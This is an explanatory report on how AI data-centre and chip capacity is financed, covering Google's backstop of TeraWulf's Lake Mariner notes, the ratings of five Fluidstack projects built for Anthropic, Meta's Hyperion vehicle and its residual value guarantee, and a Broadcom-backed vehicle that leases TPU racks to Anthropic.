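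Anthropic pays Fluidstack, Fluidstack pays rent to a company that the developer set up, and that company pays its bondholders. Google guarantees only the rent. But if Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would probably miss its rent too, so Google indirectly bears Anthropic's credit risk. Google also bears the risk that Fluidstack fails for other reasons. That kind of failure would cost Google less, because it could take over the building and might keep Anthropic as a paying customer.

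### The Lake Mariner leases and notes

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, owns the Lake Mariner campus in upstate New York. In August 2025 one of its subsidiaries leased two unfinished buildings there, CB-3 and CB-4, to Fluidstack for ten years. Together the buildings were to supply more than 200 megawatts (MW) to computing equipment. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which advised TeraWulf, put the total rent at about $3.7 billion and Google's backstop at $1.8 billion.

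Fluidstack then used an option to lease a third building, the 160 MW CB-5. Google added $1.4 billion of support, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease*. This brought its backstop to $3.2 billion, and the contracted rent rose to $6.7 billion. The rent would reach $16 billion if Fluidstack used both of its five-year extension options, but rating agencies give such options little or no value, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026).

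In October 2025, TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of 7.75% notes due in October 2030. The interest is $248 million a year. TeraWulf's revenue in 2024 was about $140 million, according to TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025). The noteholders have first claim on the assets of WULF Compute's subsidiaries and on a designated Fluidstack bank account.

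According to TeraWulf's October 2025 filing, WULF Compute repays principal twice a year, but the repayments linked to a building start only after that building is complete. TeraWulf also gave a completion guarantee, which requires it to supply the money to finish the buildings on time if the note proceeds and its earlier contributions run out.

Fluidstack's rent cannot repay the notes by 2030. Spread evenly over ten years, the $6.7 billion in rent comes to $670 million a year. Even if all three buildings had opened in July 2026 and all the rent had gone to principal, noteholders would have received only about $2.8 billion by October 2030. WULF Compute also has to pay interest and running costs, so it will need to refinance much of the debt at the rates lenders charge then.

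### Warrants as Google's fee

TeraWulf gave Google warrants in exchange for the backstop. The warrants let Google buy TeraWulf shares for one cent each. According to TeraWulf's August 2025 filing, Google received warrants for 41.0 million shares for backing the first two leases. It received warrants for another 32.5 million for backing the CB-5 lease, and Paul, Weiss put the combined stake at about 14% of the company.

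At TeraWulf's share price of $12.04 on 4 November 2026, warrants over 73.5 million shares would be worth about $884 million, or 28% of the $3.2 billion that Google had promised to cover. Even if a default cost Google the full amount, its expected loss would exceed the warrants' value only if the chance of default were above 28%. But neither side knew in 2025 what the shares would be worth a year later, so the 28% figure is weak evidence of how risky they thought the promise was.

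The warrants also distort TeraWulf's reported profits, because the company records a non-cash loss when their value rises and a non-cash gain when it falls. The Block's *TeraWulf's HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* (2026) attributes $755.7 million of the company's nearly $940 million net loss in the second quarter of 2026 to Google's warrants. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that a change in warrant values produced a gain of about $728 million in the third quarter, more than the company's entire net income.

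Google also holds warrants in Cipher, another of the miners. Cipher's third-quarter profit of $31.6 million depended on a $127.2 million gain on those warrants, as Reiner (2026) reported in *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain*.

### What happens if Fluidstack stops paying

TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), the contract behind the backstop for the first two buildings, sets out what follows a missed payment once the lease has begun:

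1. TeraWulf's subsidiary must notify Google before it can end the lease. Google may pay the rent on Fluidstack's behalf, but need not. It has 15 days to announce that it will pay and 30 days from the invoice to do so. If it pays on time, Fluidstack is not in default.
2. If the rent remains unpaid and a default follows, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, the subsidiary sends Google a default notice. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.
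3. Google can pay the overdue rent and replace Fluidstack as the tenant, or let the lease end and pay a termination fee.
4. If Google takes over, rent continues and the landlord can go on paying its noteholders on schedule. If Google lets the lease end, its fee goes directly into an account agreed with the lenders.

During the first six years of the lease, Google must take over the building if the installed equipment can use at least half of the agreed power. It can choose the fee in the third step only if the equipment can use less than that, or after the six years have passed. The notes fall due in 2030, within the six years, so until then Google would have to take over any building that met the half-power threshold. A lender that refinanced the notes in October 2030 would have less than two years of that protection left on CB-3.

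If Fluidstack misses rent but is not insolvent, Google can also postpone its decision. Google must then pay any rent Fluidstack doesn't, while TeraWulf's subsidiary pursues Fluidstack for the money and passes anything it recovers on to Google. This suits a tenant that is temporarily short of cash, and it makes no difference to noteholders which company pays.

A termination fee takes longer to arrive, and noteholders could wait 90 days from the default notice. After Google's 30-day checking period, the subsidiary has up to 45 days to send an invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay. WULF Compute has a reserve account that can cover debt payments during such a wait.

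The fee reduces the debt in one payment. Suppose noteholders are owed $600 million in principal on a building, plus six months of interest at 7.75%, and Google pays a $600 million fee. The fee repays the principal but leaves about $23 million of interest, which has to come from reserves or from the building. TeraWulf left the actual fee schedule out of the public version of the contract.

If Google pays a termination fee, it receives a stake in TeraWulf's subsidiary equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site, so TeraWulf's shareholders bear part of the fee's cost. For example, a $300 million fee on a site that cost $500 million would give Google 60% of the subsidiary.

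Google's liability could also exceed the announced $3.2 billion. The contract limits its liability to the termination fee only if Google lets the lease end. If Google takes over the lease, it owes the rent as it falls due, and the three leases total $6.7 billion over ten years. Google would then have the use of the buildings and could end a lease early, on terms that are also missing from the public version of the contract.

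Anthropic's position is less secure than the noteholders'. If Google takes over the lease, it must offer Fluidstack customers that need at least 200 MW continued access at a commercially reasonable price for up to 12 months. After that, a customer with equipment in the building would need a new agreement with Google or a new building.

### Why the Lake Mariner notes were still junk

Bloomberg Law's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025) reported that agencies were considering ratings from BB down to CCC before the sale. Moody's rated the notes Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, at the top of that range but two notches below investment grade, and investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Google Backstop' Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Moody's *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*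 lists the long leases, Google's support and the mandatory repayments as strengths. Moody's also weighed construction risk, the dependence on a few tenants and the company's experience in the sector.

Construction risk matters because each part of Google's backstop starts only when the corresponding lease does. Noteholders lent $3.2 billion in October 2025, when none of Google's support was in force. TeraWulf (2026) told investors that it had fully delivered CB-3 in early July 2026, which activated $600 million of support. Noteholders therefore had no protection from Google for more than eight months, and afterwards had 19% of the promised amount.

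The other buildings took longer. TeraWulf expected the first hall of CB-4 to start earning rent in late September 2026, but at the end of that month the campus was still running 102 MW, as in July, with 336 MW under construction. CB-5 was originally due to open in the second half of 2026, but by August TeraWulf expected to switch on the building's first hall in early 2027.

The Block reports that costs have also risen, from about $8.6 million to $9.1 million per megawatt. Across the 378 MW that Fluidstack is renting, that would add roughly $190 million. If the project's own funds run out, TeraWulf must pay under its completion guarantee. Its adjusted operating earnings for the third quarter of 2026 were negative $12.8 million, so it would have to sell assets or raise capital. In the summer of 2026 it agreed to sell its share of another Fluidstack project for about $530 million, which would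 more than cover the increase.

Noteholders could lose both the tenant and the guarantor if a building is delayed long enough. The tenant may have the right to end its lease if the delay exceeds an agreed limit. Google's backstop covers missed rent and insolvency, so it would not apply if the tenant used that right. The noteholders would then have claims on an unfinished building and on TeraWulf's promise to finish it.

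They would also have Google's warrants, which Google pledged to them until its backstop begins. But the warrants' value depends on TeraWulf's share price, which would probably fall sharply after a failure at the company's main campus.

Google's financial strength does not reduce this risk. Suppose there is a 4% chance that delays cause Fluidstack to withdraw, and that noteholders would then lose half their money. The expected loss would be 2% of $3.2 billion, or $64 million, even if the US government were the guarantor, because the guarantee would never have begun.

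Even after the lease starts, the published contract does not meet S&P's requirement that the guarantee be irrevocable. Google may cancel on ten business days' notice if TeraWulf's subsidiary has made a seriously false statement in the contract and does not correct the problem. Google's separate agreement with the lenders could restrict that right.

Google kept the delayed start in later deals. Its November 2026 support for leases that Anthropic signed directly in Kentucky begins only after construction (Moadel 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*).

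### The five projects

By August 2026 Epoch AI had identified five projects in which developers borrowed to build data centres that Fluidstack would lease for Anthropic.

| Project | Sponsor | Capacity | Debt | Interest rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.200bn | 7.75% | Ba2 / BB |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.733bn | 7.125% on the first $1.4bn | BB- |
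| Abernathy | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.300bn | 7.25% | Junk |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.250bn | 6.192% | BBB- |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.700bn | – | Probably junk |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.183bn | | |

Cipher sold the first Barber Lake notes in November 2025 and expected tenants to move in the following summer. Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025) reports that Fitch based its rating on "elevated completion risk", mainly because the schedule was tight. Some of that risk has since passed. Cipher recorded its first rent from AI data centres in the third quarter of 2026 and extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026).

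At Abernathy, in Texas, Fluidstack is both the tenant and a part-owner of the landlord, a joint venture with TeraWulf called Flash Compute. The project's notes total $1.3 billion, pay 7.25% and are due in 2030, according to Cahill (2025), the law firm that represented the initial buyers. Fluidstack had committed to lease the site for 25 years, and Google's backstop was $1.3 billion according to Paul, Weiss, equal to the principal of the notes. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025) still describes the notes as junk.

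The Lake Mariner backstop also equals the principal of the project's notes, so a low cap on Google's support does not explain the junk ratings of these two projects. The cap may leave some interest uncovered, but noteholders have no support from Google at all during construction, before the backstop takes effect.

Cipher's Barber Lake notes had the lowest known rating among the junk-rated projects, but they paid 0.625 percentage points less interest than TeraWulf's Lake Mariner notes, which Fitch rated higher. Cipher sold its notes a few weeks after TeraWulf, when investors had already seen strong demand for a similar deal, and it borrowed less than half as much.

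### Why River Bend received an investment-grade rating

Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, is building River Bend in Louisiana. In April 2026 its subsidiary sold $3.25 billion of 6.192% notes due in 2042, which S&P and Fitch rated BBB-, according to TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026). Fluidstack has agreed to pay $7 billion in rent over its 15-year lease there.

River Bend got the better rating even though its debt is about seven times its average yearly rent, compared with less than five times at Lake Mariner. But River Bend's rent can repay the whole debt. Fifteen equal yearly payments at 6.192% would be about $339 million a year, and the lease brings in an average of $467 million a year before costs. Lake Mariner will have to refinance in 2030, after only a few years of rent.

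Citigroup analysts compared River Bend with two other Fluidstack projects that Google supports. According to Deep News, the three projects had issued nearly $11 billion of bonds in total, and each received a different rating. River Bend was the only one rated investment grade, and the only one to combine a full Google guarantee of the lease, a cap on construction costs and no right for the tenant to end the lease because of delays.

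The analysts found that Google's promise differed among the three projects. In one, Google would take over the lease at the full rent, and in another it would pay 25% less than Fluidstack. In the third, a formula tied to operating costs sets the rent. According to Citigroup, the rent under the two weaker promises would still cover the debt payments, but by a smaller margin.

If, for example, Fluidstack's rent is $100 million a year and the landlord's debt payments are $70 million, the landlord has $1.43 for every dollar due that year. A 25% discount would reduce the rent to $75 million, or $1.07 for every dollar due. The landlord could still pay its lenders, but an unexpected repair bill of more than $5 million would leave it short.

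The construction terms differed as well. Under a capped-price contract, the builder absorbs most cost overruns, while at Lake Mariner the higher cost per megawatt falls on the project and then on TeraWulf. At one of Citigroup's projects, both Fluidstack and Google can also exit the lease if construction runs more than six months late, so a delay alone could leave the building without a tenant or a guarantor.

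Citigroup's comparison also suggests that the agencies rated the bonds of Meridian Arc, the largest of the five, as junk. If the three projects are all on Epoch AI's list, Meridian Arc must be one of them, because no three of the others have more than $8.2 billion of debt in total. Only River Bend's bonds were investment grade.

### Clifford Chance's three groups

Clifford Chance sorts the data-centre bonds of 2025 and 2026 by how closely their ratings follow the tenant's. In the first group, the bond's rating tracks the tenant's. A large cloud company with an investment-grade rating leases the whole campus, agrees to pay from a fixed date and backs the rent with a guarantee of the lease or of the building's residual value. The firm's examples are Meta's Hyperion campus and Oracle's Michigan campus. None of the five Fluidstack projects is in this group, because Fluidstack is the tenant in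 all of them.

Bonds in the second group are investment grade, but rating agencies rate them lower for structural risks, such as unfinished construction or a large final payment that the borrower must refinance. The tenant can be unrated if a large cloud company guarantees its lease. Clifford Chance puts River Bend in this group. Google's guarantee raises the credit behind the lease to investment grade, and the remaining construction risk helps explain why the bonds are rated far below Google's own debt.

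The third group is high-yield bonds, where the cloud company's support is capped, starts only with the rent or does not exist. Bondholders keep the construction risk, so the rating depends on the project. Lake Mariner and Abernathy are in this group because their support is capped and begins only with the lease. Barber Lake is too, given its BB- rating and Fitch's reason for it, and Meridian Arc probably is as well.

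These groups describe the bonds when they were sold, and a project's risk can change later. WULF Compute will still need to refinance its notes, but their main weakness will be gone once all the buildings at Lake Mariner are open and all of Google's support is in force. Clifford Chance advises developers to avoid that weakness by obtaining the parent company's guarantee when they sign the lease. Google would then have to accept more of the construction risk, or at least give up its right to leave when a building is late.

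Lenders seem to care little whether the cloud company is the tenant or only the guarantor. About six weeks after River Bend, Hut 8 financed Beacon Point, a Texas campus that an investment-grade cloud company was renting directly. Moody's rated those bonds Baa2, one notch higher than River Bend's, and the interest rate was about 0.2 percentage points lower. On $3.25 billion of debt, that would save $6.5 million a year. Clifford Chance warns that the timing and the protections against construction problems also differed, so the stronger tenant may not account for the whole gap.

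Google supports both River Bend and Lake Mariner, but the interest rates on their debt differ by almost 1.6 percentage points, or about $50 million a year on $3.2 billion. Market interest rates and the length of the loans explain some of the difference. Even so, a developer that already has Google's backing would probably gain more by negotiating a better guarantee and construction contract than by persuading Google to become the tenant.

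## Meta's Hyperion vehicle and its residual value guarantee, October 2025

In October 2025, a vehicle backed by Meta raised more than eight times as much from investment-grade investors as TeraWulf raised that month by selling junk-rated notes. The money is for Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana that Meta will use for its own AI models. Meta is therefore both the AI developer and the guarantor. Its residual value guarantee protects lenders if Meta leaves and the campus has lost value. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits this guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders. According to The Information, Hyperion was the first complicated data-centre deal to get a bond rating.

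### The joint venture and the borrower

Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture behind the campus and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, not including chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds paid in about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, in effect repaying part of what Meta had already spent on the site.

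Neither Meta nor the joint venture issued the bonds. The borrower is Beignet Investor LLC, a company that holds the Blue Owl funds' 80% stake. Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) traces the rent through four companies:

1. Pelican Leap, a Meta subsidiary, rents the campus from Laidley.
2. Laidley, which owns the campus, pays the power bills and other costs and passes the rest of the rent to its parent, the joint venture.
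3. The joint venture distributes money to its two owners, Meta and Beignet Investor.
4. Beignet Investor pays its bondholders.

The bond issuer is thus two levels above the company that owns the buildings. According to *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, from the credit newsletter High Yield Harry, the bondholders have a claim on the vehicle's lease income and cash accounts but probably only an unsecured claim on Meta.

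Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion. The bond manager PIMCO bought $18 billion of the debt, about two-thirds, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. Blue Owl's funds put in $2.45 billion of equity, so debt supplied about 92% of Beignet's money. Beignet raised well over the $21.6 billion needed for its 80% share of the construction budget. Interest probably explains most of the difference, because Beignet owes about $1.8 billion in interest a year and receives no rent until June 2029.

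### Four-year leases and a 16-year guarantee

Each lease starts in 2029 with an initial four-year term, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. These terms come from Meta's filings, which Moody's quotes in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Meta's initial commitment is about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year.

American data-centre leases have usually run for 10 to 15 years, but the main equipment inside lasts only four to six, according to Moody's. Meta will therefore face each lease renewal at about the time it has to decide whether to buy new chips for the buildings, and a short lease lets it put those chips somewhere else.

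Four years of rent cannot repay debt that runs until May 2049. If Beignet paid only interest until June 2029 and then repaid the debt in equal quarterly instalments, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe $24.3 billion after four years of instalments. Repaying the rest would depend on Meta staying or another company wanting a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana.

The guarantee is meant to protect lenders if neither happens. It covers the first 16 years of operation, and its threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time. If Meta ends a lease or lets it expire, and certain other conditions are met, it pays the difference between the property's value and the threshold for that property. For example, if Meta leaves the whole campus when the threshold is $24 billion and the site is worth $15 billion, it pays

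$24 billion − $15 billion = $9 billion

If the site were worth $26 billion, Meta would pay nothing. If the site were worthless, Meta would pay the full $24 billion.

If Meta left after eight years, Beignet would still owe $20.3 billion under the repayment schedule above. The site and Meta's payment would together be worth $24 billion, enough to repay the debt if bondholders are paid first. If the joint venture instead split the money by ownership, Beignet would get 80%, or $19.2 billion, which is $1.1 billion less than it owes. High Yield Harry reports that the threshold is intended to stay above the outstanding debt.

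If Meta renews the lease, four more years of rent go towards the debt, and if it leaves, it covers the shortfall, so lenders can expect payment either way. Meta makes this choice after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, and the guarantee runs until year 16. If Meta renews then too, its final lease term ends in 2049, when the debt falls due.

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. In the example, leaving costs $9 billion, while another four years at the original rent costs $12.3 billion. Leaving would therefore save Meta only $3.3 billion, before the cost of replacement capacity. But if Meta stays, it could face another shortfall at the next renewal.

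The Alliance for Affordable Energy's claim that Meta could leave in 2033 without substantial financial penalties is true only if the campus has kept its value. The group's worry about electricity bills is better founded. Entergy, the local utility, is building three gas-fired power plants for Hyperion under a 15-year agreement. If Meta left early, Entergy's other customers might have to cover the remaining cost of the plants, and Meta's guarantee would not help them because it pays the joint venture.

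### Standard and Poor's reasons for A+

S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating, and discussed its reasoning in a webinar, *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the deal itself fairly risky but thought Meta's backing lowered the risk.

Much of that backing applies during construction, when Google's support for Lake Mariner was not yet in force. The main terms, according to High Yield Harry, are that Meta must pay full rent from 1 June 2029 even if the campus is late, cannot end the leases during construction, and must pay any costs above 105% of the budget. If a $27 billion budget overran by $3 billion, the venture would absorb the first $1.35 billion and Meta would pay the other $1.65 billion.

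The repayment schedule also helps. Beignet gradually repays the whole debt from rent, so it will not have to refinance a large sum at the end, unlike TeraWulf's subsidiary, which will have to in 2030.

IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P also found "significant headroom" between the guaranteed amount and an outside appraisal of the campus. An appraisal made in 2025 is weak evidence of what the campus would sell for in a bad market. If Meta left because demand for AI computing had collapsed, other tenants would be scarce too. But a low sale price would matter more to Meta than to the bondholders, because Meta's payment rises by a dollar for every dollar the campus's value falls below the threshold.

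Bondholders are more exposed to a mistaken valuation. An independent consultant decides what the campus is worth when Meta leaves. If the consultant valued it at $18 billion but a buyer paid $15 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion instead of $9 billion. The venture would have $21 billion from the sale and Meta's payment, barely more than the $20.3 billion of debt in the example.

Meta also does not have to cover overruns caused by force majeure, and the debt depends on one campus and one utility. The guarantee protects bondholders if Meta leaves, but not if it defaults, because Meta owes both the rent and the shortfall payment.

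### Why the debt yielded 6.58%

Sharon Goldman's *Fortune* article *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) described the 6.58% yield as closer to junk-bond territory. Most of that yield, however, was the interest rate on US government debt. Beignet's spread over government debt was 2.25 percentage points, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), so the government rate was about 4.3%.

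The spread was still high for a borrower that depended so heavily on Meta. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) says Meta paid more for this financing than investors were charging on its own bonds of similar maturity. Meta could still borrow from ordinary lenders. Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) reports that Meta secured about $60 billion for data centres that month, with only half of it kept off the balance sheet.

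Bondholders had reasons to ask for a higher yield than they would on a Meta bond. Their claim was on a vehicle with an unfinished campus, and only one agency had rated the debt, which is unusual for such a large sale. Beignet also sold the debt privately, at first to a small group of investors. PIMCO was putting $18 billion into a single project and could reasonably expect extra yield for that concentration.

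The debt soon rose by about 10 points in trading, to roughly 110% of face value, a gain of $1.8 billion on $18 billion of debt. On the repayment schedule assumed above, a buyer at that price would earn about 5.6% a year, a full percentage point less than the original buyers. Meta's credit and the contracts had hardly changed in that time, so much of the original buyers' extra yield was probably needed to sell an unfamiliar and very large deal quickly.

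If Beignet could have borrowed everything at 5.6%, it would have owed about $270 million less interest in the first year. Meta bears most of this cost through the rent. In return, it gets leases it can leave after four years and keeps the debt off its own balance sheet.

### Does Meta control the venture?

Under US accounting rules, a company must consolidate a vehicle like this one if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the vehicle. Consolidating means including the vehicle's assets and debts in the company's own accounts.

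Meta reported a maximum exposure to loss of $45.95 billion in its annual report, according to IFR. Three of its commitments add up to nearly that much: $12.3 billion of initial rent, a $28 billion guarantee and a 20% share of the development budget ($5.4 billion). This rough reconstruction shows how the exposure can exceed the debt. The $45.95 billion is a notional amount, and Meta would lose close to that much only if the campus became almost worthless early on.

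The dispute is therefore about whether Meta has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's performance. Meta says it does not. *Beyond the hype*, by Deep Quarry and McKenna, reports that Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal* found some of the assumptions behind Meta's accounting implausible for a campus built to Meta's own needs. Meta also manages the construction and the property, and its decision to renew or leave will largely determine what the venture earns. Meta's best reply is that a tenant's right to leave does not let the tenant decide how the owner finances, sells or re-lets the building. The Alliance for Affordable Energy notes that Meta had to give up essential financial decisions about the campus to keep the debt off its balance sheet.

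Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a note auditors must write about especially difficult judgements. The firm called the question of control "especially challenging". IFR read the note as a warning that the decision was borderline. Deep Quarry and McKenna don't consider such notes a red flag in themselves, since most concern complicated estimates, but they find this one informative because it was new and involved an unusual transaction. The note is good evidence that the judgement was hard, but not that Meta got it wrong.

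Bondholders do not need Meta to control the venture, because Meta would owe the same rent and guarantee payment whether or not it consolidated Beignet. The accounting matters more to people who judge Meta's debts from its balance sheet. Moody's has warned that reported lease liabilities may understate what companies like Meta will probably pay.

IFR doubted that other companies could rely on the structure, because a different auditor might require consolidation. Meta used it again in July 2026. Its venture with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, has $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases that can be extended to 20 years, and a guarantee threshold that starts at about $13 billion, according to Meta (2026). As at Hyperion, the threshold starts slightly above the debt.

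### What a lab could copy

An AI lab could copy nearly all of Meta's contract by renting from a special-purpose vehicle, starting payments on a fixed date, covering large overruns and promising to make up any shortfall if it left. Clifford Chance recommends that a tenant with a right to leave early owe a payment large enough to cover the outstanding debt, which is close to what Meta agreed to. The firm also recommends requiring the landlord's consent before a tenant transfers its lease to a financially weaker company, and keeping the original guarantor bound unless the new tenant meets the agreed standard.

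The lab could not match Meta's ability to pay. A lab would be most likely to abandon a campus when its revenue had fallen, and a general slump in demand for AI would reduce the campus's value at the same time. Meta would probably still have its advertising income in such a slump. In the eight-year example, a $15 billion sale without Meta's $9 billion would leave bondholders $5.3 billion short. If there were a 40% chance that the lab could not pay anything in that situation, bondholders' expected loss would be about $2.1 billion.

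Anthropic's cash in mid-2026 would have covered a $9 billion shortfall many times over. But a guarantee like Meta's covers the first 16 years after the building opens, so lenders would have to judge how much cash Anthropic would have left in the 2040s after meeting its other commitments.

Clifford Chance notes that good lease terms can improve a bond's rating only up to a ceiling set by the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent. For a rating like Hyperion's, an AI lab would need a stronger company to guarantee the residual value, and that company would bear the cost if the lab left after four years.

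## The Broadcom-backed vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic, 2026

Broadcom, a financially stronger company than Anthropic, backs Anthropic's payments for chips. In June 2026 a vehicle called AI XPV Platform arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy racks of tensor processing units (TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom) and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt. Investors agreed to lend the other $4.5 billion at a higher rate without Broadcom's support, so the deal gives unusually clear evidence of what a guarantee is worth to an AI lab.

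### How the vehicle pays for the chips

The investment firm Apollo led the financing, with Blackstone and a group of banks. Apollo (2026) presented it as the first transaction in a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Quartz (2026), an Apollo unit called Atlas SP Partners set up the vehicle, and other investors took about half the debt.

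Broadcom passed existing contracts to the vehicle. In its report for the quarter to 3 May 2026, Broadcom says that on 8 June it arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy AI racks and the related leases to a customer. Broadcom names neither the partner nor the customer, but the terms match the deal that Apollo announced the next day.

The suppliers get their money when the racks arrive, while Anthropic pays over five years. At an average interest rate of 6%, repaying the whole $34.5 billion in equal monthly payments would cost Anthropic about $8.0 billion a year, or 12% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The racks use slightly more than a gigawatt, so the debt comes to at most $34.5 million per megawatt. TeraWulf's buildings at Lake Mariner cost about $9.1 million per megawatt, so the chips cost almost four times as much as the buildings, and they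 age much faster.

Quartz reports that the vehicle also has some equity but does not give the amount. Equity of $1.8 billion, for example, would cover 5% of the purchase price and absorb the first losses.

### Sixteen drawdowns

The vehicle borrows in stages as racks arrive. Epoch AI expected about 16 installments over a little more than a year, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. The lenders have already committed the full amount. Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Apollo, describes the money as "committed, certain capital" in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026). As long as Anthropic keeps to its contract, the last $10.5 billion should be available even if investors have lost interest in AI by then.

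Borrowing in stages also avoids the main weakness of the Lake Mariner notes, whose buyers lent the full amount months before any of Google's support took effect. In the June deal, the debt, the collateral and the guarantee grow together. Broadcom's exposure rises as the racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays its rent, with a maximum of $29 billion.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the vehicle draws the $30 billion of supported debt in 16 equal monthly amounts, and Anthropic's rent repays each draw in 60 equal monthly payments at 5.75%. The supported debt peaks at about $26.7 billion at the last draw, because the rent has already repaid part of the earlier draws. It falls to $15.3 billion two years later and to $9.1 billion a year after that.

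Early repayments like these probably explain why Broadcom's maximum is lower than the $30 billion it supports. That maximum is still $2.3 billion above the peak in this example, so either the actual repayments are slower or the promise also covers some unpaid interest.

### Three tranches and a default

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
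| A1 | $6.0bn | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The supported tranches make up 87% of the total, perhaps because so much of the money comes from insurers. Apollo owns the insurer Athene, and Blackstone took part through its credit and insurance business.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. After a sale, A1 and A2 investors get the proceeds first, and Broadcom pays them whatever they are still owed, up to its maximum. Suppose Anthropic defaults after repaying a third of each tranche, and the racks sell for $10 billion. If A1 and A2 investors share that money in proportion to what they are owed, the losses are as follows.

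| Tranche | Still owed | From the sale | From Broadcom | Loss | Loss without Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $4bn | $2bn | $2bn | $0 | $2bn |
| A2 | $16bn | $8bn | $8bn | $0 | $8bn |
| B | $3bn | $0 | $0 | $3bn | $3bn |
| Total | $23bn | $10bn | $10bn | $3bn | $13bn |

If the racks sold for $22 billion instead, A1 and A2 investors would get their full $20 billion, B investors would lose $1 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. Up to $20 billion, every extra dollar from the sale saves Broadcom a dollar. Above that, the extra money goes to B investors, so Broadcom has no financial reason to hold out for a better price.

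Tranche B investors would do better if Broadcom took over the lease and kept paying the full rent. Suppose the remaining rent is worth $23 billion today, just enough to repay all three tranches. Broadcom would owe that amount but could rent the racks to another customer. A sale would cost Broadcom $10 billion, so taking over the lease is cheaper only if the new customer's payments are worth more than $13 billion. That is $3 billion more than the sale price because Broadcom would also be repaying tranche B, which it never guaranteed.

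A takeover would also keep the debt payments on schedule, whereas selling a gigawatt of equipment could take months.

Quartz calls Broadcom's promise a residual value support agreement, but unlike Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, it covers a default by the tenant.

### How much the guarantee saves

A2 investors accept 2.75 percentage points less than B investors, which saves $660 million a year while the whole $24 billion is outstanding. If each part of the debt is repaid in equal monthly payments over five years, the saving totals about $1.8 billion, compared with $3.3 billion if it were all repaid at the end.

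A2 investors have a claim on the racks ahead of B investors, so they would accept a lower rate even without Broadcom's guarantee. Epoch AI therefore treats the gap between the two rates as an upper bound on the value of the guarantee.

A rough model can separate the two effects. Assume that Broadcom always pays, that B investors lose everything in a default, and that investors in both tranches want an expected return of 5.75%. If p is the chance of default in a year, B's interest rate implies

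1.085 × (1 − p) = 1.0575

which makes p about 2.5%. Without Broadcom, A2's rate r would have to satisfy

(1 + r) × (1 − p × share of A2 lost in a default) = 1.0575

| Share of A2 that the racks would repay | A2's rate without Broadcom | Yearly saving from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.50% | $660m |
| 20% | 7.94% | $525m |
| 40% | 7.38% | $392m |
| 60% | 6.83% | $260m |
| 80% | 6.29% | $129m |

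If proceeds from the racks would repay 60% of A2, the guarantee accounts for only 1.1 of the 2.75 points, and A2's place in the repayment order accounts for the other 1.65.

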